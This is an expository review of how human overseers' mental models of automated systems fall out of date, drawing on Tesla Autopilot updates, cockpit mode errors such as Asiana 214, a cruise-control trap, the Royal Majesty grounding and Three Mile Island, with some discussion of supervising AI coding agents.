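# How human overseers lose track of AI systems whose behavior changes

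## Overseers, mental models and the ways a system can change

People now supervise much of the machinery they once operated by hand, including aircraft, ships, chemical plants and cars. More recently, they have begun to supervise AI systems that write and run software. An overseer is the person responsible for monitoring such a system and stepping in when it errs. Overseers need a fairly accurate idea of what the system will do, and that idea can become wrong simply because the system has changed.

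A driver in Seattle ran into this problem in March 2019. His commute passed a junction where a carpool lane leaves the freeway on the left, with a barrier between the two roads. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had handled the junction without trouble for about six months. Then his car received software update 2019.5.15 and began steering toward the barrier. Futurism's *Video Shows Tesla Autopilot Steering Toward Highway Barriers* describes his dashcam footage, in which the car passes the divider correctly several times, then veers toward it so sharply that he has to take over. Mayersen's *Tesla Autopilot is steering towards lane dividers again* reports that the same driver had seen the fault in an earlier Tesla in 2018. An update removed it, it came back that October, and another update removed it again.

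The driver knew the number of the new version, since he put it in the title of his post. But a version number doesn't indicate how a car will behave at a particular junction. How do people in his position get the wrong idea of what the machine they are watching will do? Do they notice the mistake, and what could designers and companies show or tell them that would help?

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors a machine while it carries out the task. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives general directions and leaves the details to the staff. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A driver using Autopilot does small versions of all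 six. She picks a destination, switches the system on, watches the road, works out why the car is slowing, takes the wheel if she thinks it shouldn't be, and remembers the spot for next time.

Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, argue that the human part of the job becomes more important as the machine improves, and that automation also changes the type and amount of feedback people receive. An operator who adjusts a valve by hand finds out at once how the plant responds, but one who watches a controller adjust it sees a number settle on a screen and may learn little about why it settled there.

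### What a mental model is and where it comes from

Through learning, a person forms a mental model of a system, which is a set of beliefs about how it behaves and when to trust it. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, observed that the term was widespread in the research literature but that surprisingly few people had defined it. They defined a mental model by its uses, as whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They conceded that this definition does not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general. That vagueness does little harm for oversight, which depends mostly on prediction. For example, a driver with no expectation of what the car will do in the next two seconds cannot tell an ordinary maneuver from the start of a bad one.

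The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues started with the idea that a mental model is a person's understanding of how something works. A field study of eight petrochemical panel operators led them to widen it. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* sets out their revised version, which also includes how the system fails and what workarounds exist. This version suits overseers well because they are there to catch failures. A poor grasp of how the system fails is a serious handicap for them, even though they can get by with a rough idea of its inner workings.

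People build these mental models largely by predicting what a system will do and then checking. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) gives the simple example of a driver who expects the car to accelerate when they press the gas pedal. The driver compares this expectation with what the car does and revises the belief when the two differ.

A user's mental model of a device comes only partly from experience with it. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a long review of how people and complex systems fail together, points out that users carry over their models of older devices to new ones that look similar. They also fill gaps by trying things out. Instruction supplies some of what experience leaves out, especially rare emergencies that a person may not meet in years of ordinary work. No course covers every circumstance,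 so people infer the rest.

A wrong belief about a device survives until the user sees a prediction fail, and several things can delay this. Woods and colleagues note that many computerized devices give users too little feedback to learn how the parts relate. People also tend to stay with a few methods they know well, which keeps them away from the areas they misunderstand, and the situations that would expose the misunderstanding may be rare. The problem is worse when a device looks simple, because its users do not suspect there is more to know. A long run without surprises therefore supports a person's mental model only for the situations they have met.

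### Why oversight depends on the model

This matters because overseers cannot check everything. The difficulty is clearest with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as file editors and web browsers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a conscientious supervisor of an agent would have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it selects and the values it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and its output. The agent generates this material faster than anyone can properly review it. Even where full review is possible, it may be self-defeating, because "exhaustive review would forfeit the point of delegation" (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

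Changing how much detail overseers see replaces one kind of missed error with another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

So overseers check only a sample of what a system does, and their mental models guide what they check. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which people supervise an agent more or less closely depending on what they believe it can do. Developers described something similar when Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Some relied on spot checks. One said that knowing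 what the agent usually gets wrong, and what it almost always gets right, helped in planning work with it. Another instead read and approved every line, reasoning that other people's decisions depended on knowing exactly what the code did. That policy is sound as long as the volume of code permits it, but another interviewee complained that the volume was very high.

Overseers seem to rely more on their mental model of a system as they gain experience. According to a summary on the members' forum of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users of Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approve every action in roughly 20 percent of sessions. The share rises above 40 percent as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They have largely stopped inspecting each step and instead watch for signs of trouble, which is reasonable as long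 as their sense of what trouble looks like is up to date.

Suppose an agent writes reliable database code and careless tests. Its overseer learns to skim the database code and read the tests closely. If a change to the agent reverses its strengths, an overseer who keeps this habit will skim the work that now needs close reading. The overseer is no lazier than before and may be checking just as much.

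### Four kinds of change

Some changes in behavior are part of a system's design. A car with only cruise control on holds its speed and leaves the steering to the driver. With automatic steering on as well, it also steers itself around bends. The road and the software are the same in both cases, but the car is in a different mode, a state that determines how a system responds to a given input. Either the driver or the car may switch modes. Some of the Tesla owners in the interview study *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023) described the automation disengaging for reasons they could not identify. Someone who loses track of the mode is liable to make a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another.

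A new version, by contrast, can change what the system does within a mode. The Seattle driver, for example, was using the same mode, Autopilot, before and after the update. A new version can also bring back an old fault. After one update, a writer for Electrek found that FSD Beta, Tesla's more advanced system, twice veered toward the median strip. He called this "brand new behavior," though it reminded him of a fault with exit ramps that Tesla had fixed years before.

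Some owners relearn the system after each update. One driver in the interview study tests every update on the same sections of road. If the car does something really bad a few times in one section, he does not use the system there until the next update. Another sees no reason to keep re-driving a familiar area between updates, since the car will act much as it did before. Both habits depend on the driver knowing when a new version has arrived. Tesla makes this fairly easy to check. Its notice *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* lists version 2023.44.30 as containing a particular remedy and explains where in the car's menus an owner can find the installed version.

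A system that adapts continuously can change without a release to mark the change. A junk-mail filter that learns from each message its user discards will treat next month's mail a little differently from this month's. A vehicle that stores its driver's preferences can change in the same way. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that the driver's habits can shift and stored preferences go stale, while software updates alter what the vehicle can do. The driver's expectations of the vehicle are changing too, so there is no obvious day to re-test it on a familiar stretch of road.

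Finally, the AI model at the core of a system may stay the same while the parts around it change. A coding agent, for example, combines a model with written instructions, tools and limits on what it may do. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues called the instruction file the most important asset of all and constantly revised it. Another maintained a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. If a colleague edits either file overnight, the same model may respond differently to the same request in the morning. A new filter on the system's answers would have a similar effect. The person who has to catch the errors may not make these choices or even hear about them. One interviewee had obtained an agent through another team and thought that team had probably picked the model.

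### Being wrong about the state and being wrong about the version

To distinguish these cases, we can write a system's output as f_v(x, s), where x is the input, s is the system's current state, and v is its version. The function f_v is the whole rule by which version v turns inputs and states into outputs.

A switch between built-in modes changes s but leaves the rule alone. The other kinds of change alter the rule, so they count as changes of v. This makes v broader than the version number a manufacturer publishes. For example, rewriting an agent's instructions changes v even if the model's name stays the same. The boundary is partly a matter of convention, since a system's stored memory of its user could be described as a very elaborate state. But it is more useful to count lasting adaptation under v, because an overseer can hope to learn a handful of modes in advance but cannot learn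 every memory a system might accumulate.

The overseer has a belief ŝ about the current state and a mental model m of the system's rule. For input x, the overseer expects m(x, ŝ), while the system produces f_v(x, s). The expectation can be wrong because ŝ differs from s, because m differs from f_v, or both. A driver who thinks automatic steering is on when it is off is wrong about s. The Seattle driver was right about s, but his mental model m matched the rule of the previous version.

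An error in m may stay hidden for a long time. Two versions of a system can behave the same on nearly every input and differ only at, say, one lane divider. The overseer's predictions will all be correct until they meet an input on which the versions differ, so past success under an old version is weaker evidence than it seems. Mayersen reports that Teslas on Autopilot had passed one stretch of road 85,000 times before a driver died there in 2018, and adds that such a record does not prevent a later update from introducing a fatal flaw.

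An automation surprise occurs when a person finds that an automated system is not doing what they expected. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, gives two main causes, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation. These correspond closely to errors about f_v and errors about s, although a mental model may be inadequate because it was never right, not only because it is out of date. Mauro argues that no single remedy can deal with both causes. A clear indicator light can correct a mistaken belief about the mode, but it would not have helped the Seattle driver, who knew that Autopilot was on. Displaying the version number would identify v, but the driver would still have to find out what f_v does. Even a user who has seen a new version give a different output from the old one on the same input may be unable to say why, a problem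 called update opacity.

### Why the older evidence comes from cockpits and process plants

People have supervised automation in aviation and the process industries for decades. Rouse and Morris reported in 1985 that researchers were replacing the word "manual" with "supervisory," because the operator's work increasingly consisted of detecting, diagnosing and compensating for failures in automatically controlled systems. After serious failures, investigators reconstruct what the operators saw and did, leaving a record for other researchers to study. According to Woods and colleagues, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did much to draw engineers, psychologists and regulators into this work.

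Simulators are the other great advantage. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, and people often cannot describe their own, so researchers have to infer it from behavior. In a simulator, they can stage a rare situation and see what a trained operator expects to happen. But the automation generally stays the same throughout a session, so these studies are most informative about operators who mistake its current state or never learned some part of the rule. Recent experiments with AI provide more direct evidence about people whose knowledge was correct until someone changed the system.

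## Mode error and mode awareness in the cockpit

### From word processors to autopilots

Psychologists first studied mode error in office software. Some early text editors had one mode for typing and another for commands, so the same letter key might insert a letter or delete a line. A typist who forgot which mode was on would press a key meant for the other mode. Woods and colleagues quote the psychologist Donald Norman's tongue-in-cheek recipe for producing such mistakes, which is to let people do something "one way in one mode and another way in another mode."

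A word processor is a fairly safe place to make a mode error. The typist works at her own pace, and the software does nothing until she presses a key. The mode changes only when she changes it. Her error is always one of commission, meaning something she did, and she usually sees the result at once.

Pilots can make the same simple error with far worse results. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountainside, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew could enter either an angle or a rate of descent through the same display. Woods and colleagues report that they seem to have entered 33, meaning 3.3 degrees, while the automation was in the mode that treats those digits as 3,300 feet per minute. At approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been only about 900 feet per minute, and the crew had less than a minute to notice the difference.

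Unlike the early word processors, flight automation also changes modes by itself. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) argued that the older idea of mode error was too narrow for such machines. A pilot who has made no wrong selection can still end up in the wrong mode, and the error may then be one of omission, a failure to step in.

### Direct and indirect mode changes

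A direct mode change follows immediately from an operator's instruction. In an indirect mode change, the system switches modes without an instruction, usually because it has reached a target or a sensor reading has crossed a limit. The Boeing 737-300, which Sarter and Woods studied, makes both kinds of change during an ordinary takeoff.

The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, starts in a standby mode labeled ARM. The pilot pushes the levers partway forward and presses the takeoff button, which directly changes the mode to N1. In this mode, the autothrottle drives the levers forward to takeoff thrust. When the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the mode changes to THR HOLD without anyone pressing anything. The levers stay where they are, but the autothrottle stops driving them and the pilot can move them freely.

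Suppose the pilot decides to abandon the takeoff and pulls the levers back. At 80 knots they stay back, but at 40 knots the autothrottle is still in N1 and will push them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Whether pulling the levers back stops the aircraft depends only on a mode change that the pilot did not make.

Other indirect mode changes protect the aircraft. In vertical speed mode, the pilot chooses a rate of climb and the autopilot holds it. If the rate is too high, airspeed falls, and when it falls far enough the system switches to level change mode, which gives priority to airspeed. The rate of climb may then change sharply with no action by the crew.

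An instruction can also change a mode that the pilot did not intend to change. Sarter and Woods suggest that this contributed to the crash of another A320, at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which normally only gives the automation a new target. But when the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, as it was then, the same selection activates a mode called OPEN DESCENT. The engines went to idle, so the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending too steeply. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

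Sarter and Woods think the pilot probably missed the change because he had no reason to expect one. Pilots don't watch the mode display continuously, but look at it when they think something is about to happen. A pilot who doesn't know that an action can change the mode won't check the display after taking that action. A gap in his understanding of the rules therefore leads to a mistaken belief about the current mode. This is also why mode awareness has to include the next mode as well as the present one.

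### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods wanted to know which functions gave working pilots trouble, concentrating on the flight management system, a set of linked computers that can fly a programmed route from shortly after takeoff through landing. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by the researcher Earl Wiener, about 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods used a questionnaire to ask 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline to describe actual incidents, and 135 replied.

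Twenty-eight of the reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, most often the switch from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, or VNAV, the mode in which the computer calculates a descent and flies it. Pilots often could not picture the path it had calculated. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so but did not correct the cruising altitude in the computer, and the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. By the time they worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they began the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the calculated path.

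Even more of the reports, 54, mainly involved differences between software versions rather than modes. The airline's aircraft were running three slightly different versions, and each required a different format for certain entries. Pilots would type an altitude restriction in a format that worked on one aircraft and get the message "Invalid Entry" on another. Some of these mix-ups contributed to altitude violations. In the previous section's terms, these were errors about the system's version, which pilots could make even when they were right about its state.

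Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a memorable incident to report may have been the most likely to reply. The counts are therefore better evidence of the kinds of trouble pilots had than of how often they had it. Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 and saw much the same difficulties late in the training, after the crews had mastered the basic operations.

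The two researchers designed one simulator flight around these trouble spots. Twenty pilots took part. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a ground trainer. An instructor acted as both copilot and air traffic controller while an observer took notes. The researchers tested the pilots with events such as the loss of the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. During quiet moments, they also asked the pilots what the system would do.

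Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on tasks that depended on knowing what the automation was doing or would do next.

| Task or question | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Include disconnecting the autothrottle in the procedure for stopping a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both of the main mode indications during the takeoff roll | 5 |
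| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available | 5 |
| Give all three ways of leaving the approach mode once it is following the runway signals | 3 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in one common type of VNAV descent | 9 |

In the aborted takeoff described above, the levers come forward again. The sixteen pilots who missed this said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines and brake. When the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, three realized they had left out a step, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case." One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

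To test the pilots' knowledge of the approach mode, the researchers asked what they would do if a controller told them to change heading and altitude to avoid traffic. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would not have worked. Six, for example, thought they could leave the mode by pressing its button a second time. When the glideslope failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though its indications had disappeared from the display they were looking straight at.

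Experience helped on some tasks. Nine of the fourteen experienced pilots could say what happens when a pilot climbs too steeply in vertical speed mode, while none of the six trainees could. Five trainees but only two experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode to reach it, and then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods found a major difference between the groups on only a few tasks, and the aborted takeoff was not one of them.

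This was a small study, and much of it measured what pilots said they would do. A pilot who leaves the autothrottle out of a spoken answer might still feel the levers move and hold them back. But the pilots also had more time to think than an emergency would have allowed. Some were surprised by their own mistakes, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots cannot report knowledge gaps they are unaware of, so Sarter and Woods suspected that surveys understate the problem.

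### A trap in a cruise control

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) traces mode problems to three sources: people misidentify the current mode, misunderstand what it does, or fail to predict the consequences of the next mode change. The Strasbourg crew apparently misidentified the mode. A pilot who expects the levers to stay back at 40 knots may know that the autothrottle is in N1 but misunderstand what N1 does. The trainees who could not say what happens after too steep a climb failed to predict a mode change.

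*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyzes a mode problem that Asaf Degani had while driving on a rainy night. He set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, meaning to coast down the ramp and into a curve at the end. The car slowed as he expected until it dropped just below 40. Then the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which luckily was empty.

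Andre and Degani describe the system as a set of states linked by transitions. The table below lists their five states, with short names added, and what happens in each if the driver takes their foot off the gas and nothing else changes.

| State | How the system gets there | With the driver's foot off the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver switches the cruise control off | Car keeps slowing |
| On | Driver switches it on but sets no speed | Car keeps slowing |
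| Stored | Driver brakes after setting a speed | Car keeps slowing |
| Override | Driver presses the gas to go faster than the set speed | Car slows to the set speed, then enters Active |
| Active | Driver sets or resumes a speed, or the car slows to it from Override | Car holds the set speed |

When a driver lifts a foot from the pedal at highway speed, the car therefore keeps slowing if the cruise control is in the On state, but slows only to 40 if it is in Override. The controls look the same in both states, and this car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. Andre and Degani conclude that a driver who cannot remember the earlier steps cannot tell which outcome to expect, even with "an absolutely complete and accurate model" of the system.

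A universal remote control can have the same flaw. Its mute button silences the television in TV mode and does nothing in VCR mode, and nothing on the remote shows which mode button the user pressed last.

### Finding traps before anyone falls into them

The trap is visible in the table, so an analyst can look for similar ones before a product goes on sale. The method requires two state diagrams, one for the machine and one for the user. The user's diagram is nearly always simpler. A driver might think cruise control has only two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed," and believe the car takes over only when the driver presses a button.

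The analyst starts both diagrams in matching states and puts them through the same events. When the driver sets the speed at 40, both diagrams show the car in control. When the driver presses the gas, both show the driver in control. The diagrams diverge at the event that surprised Degani, when the driver releases the gas and the car slows to 40. The driver's diagram still shows the driver in control, but the machine's diagram shows that control has returned to the car.

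A person can check cruise control by hand, because five machine states and two user states make at most ten pairs. Aircraft are much harder to check. Degani and colleagues point out that a complex system has several subsystems, each with its own modes, so its overall status is a list of all the active modes. Four subsystems with six modes each would have 6⁴, or 1,296, possible combinations. A computer can check that many and flag each one in which the user's diagram leads to a wrong prediction.

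Such a search can reveal faults that need different remedies. If the user's diagram is wrong but the display contains enough information to correct it, better instruction may be enough. But when the display looks identical in two states that lead to different results, as in Degani's car, the user cannot learn from instruction which state the machine is in, so the designer has to change the display or the machine's logic.

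The method's weak point is the user's diagram, which an analyst has to infer from manuals, training courses and interviews. It may not match what real users believe. Woods and colleagues therefore recommend using state diagrams to form hypotheses and then watching practitioners use the device in situations that go beyond textbook cases.

Engineers at MIT have a coarser method that they can use before they have a finished design, simulators or detailed models (Thomas, 2018). It is part of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a family of techniques that treats an accident as a failure of control. Thomas's lecture slides describe a controller as choosing actions based on its beliefs about the thing it controls, and forming those beliefs partly from feedback. The analyst looks for an action that would be dangerous in some circumstances, then asks what false belief would make it seem sensible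 and what missing or misleading feedback could produce that belief. For Degani's car, the dangerous action is coasting into a curve with the cruise control engaged. The false belief is that the car will keep slowing, and the missing feedback is any sign that the cruise control is on.

Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapt STPA to mode problems and use it to write design requirements that would remove them. Their example is the Boeing 777 autopilot. Basnight, in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, applies STPA to aircraft that fly partly like helicopters and partly like airplanes, and whose operators may have formed their expectations on either. These analyses can identify plausible traps while they are still cheap to remove. Trials with pilots would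 be needed to establish how many errors that prevents.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

The 777 was a natural choice for Bishop and colleagues. On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates U.S. air accidents, published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

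The crew were making a visual approach in clear weather. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777. An experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot was observing. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above its proper path.

To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have preselected. That altitude was 3,000 feet, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. The aircraft was already below it, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. As a side effect in this mode, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the switch to HOLD.

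The pilot then lowered the nose to descend. At 500 feet the airspeed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots and was still dropping rapidly, with the engines at idle. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The investigators attributed the loss of automatic speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic." He did not understand how the autopilot and autothrottle work together in flight level change, or what happens when a pilot overrides the autothrottle in that mode. The instructor did not know that flight level change was on, because the pilot flying had probably not called out the mode when he selected it and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

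A small difference in timing might have prevented the crash. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then switching the instructor's side back on. On this flight, the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone into its speed mode and held 137 knots.

The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot among the accident's contributing factors. It found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, and that this "increased the likelihood of mode error."

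### Is mode confusion just pilot error?

A skeptic could argue that "mode confusion" is a euphemism for pilot error. The Asiana crew had a display of their airspeed, and watching it is a basic part of flying. The NTSB's findings partly support this view. All four items in its statement of probable cause concern what the crew did or failed to do, and it lists the complexity of the automation only as a contributing factor.

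Woods, Sarter and their colleagues argue in a review that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. If the controls for angle and rate of descent were separate, a forgetful crew could still make other mistakes, but not the one that seems to have happened at Strasbourg.

If the design is partly at fault, different crews should repeatedly make the same error at the same point, whereas errors that are mainly the fault of individual pilots should be scattered across many functions. There is good evidence that different crews do repeat the same errors. After the Strasbourg crash, it emerged that a British Airways crew had earlier flown an A320 by rate of descent while believing they had selected an angle, and had broken off the approach after a ground proximity warning. Another airline had two similar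 incidents on record. In the simulator, sixteen of twenty pilots left out the same step. Someone who took part in the NTSB's board meeting on Flight 214 wrote in a 2023 article for Informa Markets, a trade publisher, that even the ground instructor who taught the captain's class had not understood how the 777's autothrottle behaved in HOLD.

The cruise-control analysis does not rely on any driver's record. Anyone can confirm from the diagram that the car itself has two states that look alike but respond differently.

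None of this shows that a confusing design caused a particular crash. Investigators know how the flight ended, and they can easily find a confusing mode in almost any modern cockpit. To argue convincingly that the design contributed, they need evidence that the crew's actions would have made sense in another mode or under another rule. Flight 214 meets that standard fairly well, because pulling the levers to idle is reasonable for a pilot who expects the autothrottle to restore the speed when needed. That expectation does not fully explain why three pilots failed to watch the airspeed, for which the investigators also cited fatigue, workload and reliance on automation.

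The choice of label affects who is expected to fix the problem. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain a safe speed, according to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014). The NTSB called for both a simpler design and better training, and addressed recommendations to Boeing as well as the airline. At British Airways, training captains had responded to the A320 incident by devising their own lessons to prevent a repeat. Captain C. Seaman, the airline's head of safety, objected that the shortcoming was still in the aircraft, "a trap ready to catch a poor unsuspecting soul," and that the lessons relied on pilots' adaptability to make up for it.

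## Automation surprise in cockpits, ships and process plants

A pilot can make a mode error and not learn of it for some time. The moment the pilot finds out is called an automation surprise. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how these surprises arise in airline cockpits. The crew believes the automation will do one thing when it is set up to do another. The flight may continue normally until the aircraft does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

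Mode errors are only one cause of a mismatch between what operators expect and what the automation does. A faulty sensor or a wrong number typed in the right mode can also cause one, as can an indirect mode change, even when no one has made a mistake. Mode errors don't always lead to surprise, since a pilot may happen to change the mode again before the error matters.

### Three conditions

Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions coincide:

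1. The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the person.
2. The person's mental model of how the system works in different situations has gaps.
3. The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

The combination matters because a person can keep up with a system that changes state by itself either by predicting the change or by seeing it. A pilot who knows that the autothrottle releases the thrust levers at 64 knots needs little help from the display, and a pilot who doesn't know this could still notice the change if the display made it obvious. A pilot who can neither predict nor see the change will be wrong about the current state until something else corrects the mistake.

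### Why crews notice late

Woods and Sarter report that crews generally detected the gap from the aircraft's behavior rather than from displays of the automation's status. They noticed it when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or passed through an altitude where it should have leveled off.

Crews have less time to recover when they notice a mode change only from the aircraft's behavior. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute toward an assigned altitude of 10,000 feet, and at 7,000 feet the autopilot leaves the mode that would have leveled it off. The crew has two minutes to deal with the change if they see it on the display, but no time if they notice it only when the aircraft climbs past its assigned altitude.

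The information operators miss is often already on the display. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from its observability, which depends on how much mental work a person must do to understand it. The mode labels in the cockpits they studied were available but hard to observe because they abbreviated the current configuration and gave little sign that it had changed or what would happen next. One pilot remarked that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Their test of observability is whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for.

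Pilots' own incident reports show the same problem. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 entries in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a U.S. database, and found 234 reports in which automation had surprised an airline crew. In 73 percent of them, the aircraft's behavior surprised the crew. In 64 percent of all cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20 percent of all cases and in 69 percent of those where the aircraft had strayed from its course.

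These figures probably overstate how often crews notice late, because a pilot has more reason to file a report after straying from an assigned altitude than after spotting an unexpected mode label and correcting it. Still, the reports show that late discovery happens regularly in real flights, and that someone on the ground may be the one who discovers the problem.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

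A ship's crew can fail to notice a problem even though events move more slowly at sea. The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995. The following night it ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was.

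The ship's autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It then estimated the ship's position from the last known position, heading and speed, without allowing for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea gradually pushed the ship off course to the west-southwest, while the map on the radar screen showed it following its planned track.

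The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps that lasted one second in total. It then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in characters much smaller than those of the position. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally worked. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot's designers had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank or unchanging positions. A separate alarm on the autopilot sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 meters from one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same heading and speed data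 and agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound as the ship drifted.

The officers had come to depend on this alarm. On earlier voyages, a poor satellite signal had made the radar map jump and usually set the alarm off. On this voyage neither happened. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plots matched the map. An older radio navigation system on board, Loran-C, showed the true position when the crew checked it after the grounding. The second officer, who had the last watch, regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed.

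On the evening of June 10, the chief officer was looking for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A target appeared on the radar at about the expected time, bearing and distance, but it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The glare of the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he saw no need to, because the map showed the ship on track. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. When lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

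At about 10:20 p.m. the ship suddenly veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded at 10:25, before the helmsman could respond. The receiver had been on dead reckoning for about 33 hours.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Operators in a nuclear plant's control room have only their instruments, unlike the Royal Majesty's lookouts, who could see lights and breaking water. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened automatically, as designed, when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

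The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a control room light meant to help operators tell whether a valve had closed showed only that the control system had sent it a signal to close. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications, and the leak through the valve continued for over two hours.

Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But the operators had learned to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a specified level, and they feared the whole system was filling up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was then without water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that full flow from the pumps would have prevented this even with the valve stuck open.

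More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and nothing in the control room separated the important ones from the rest. The operators knew that something was wrong but had the wrong explanation for it. Woods and Sarter's account is mainly about how people discover that something is wrong, but these operators also needed to work out what it was.

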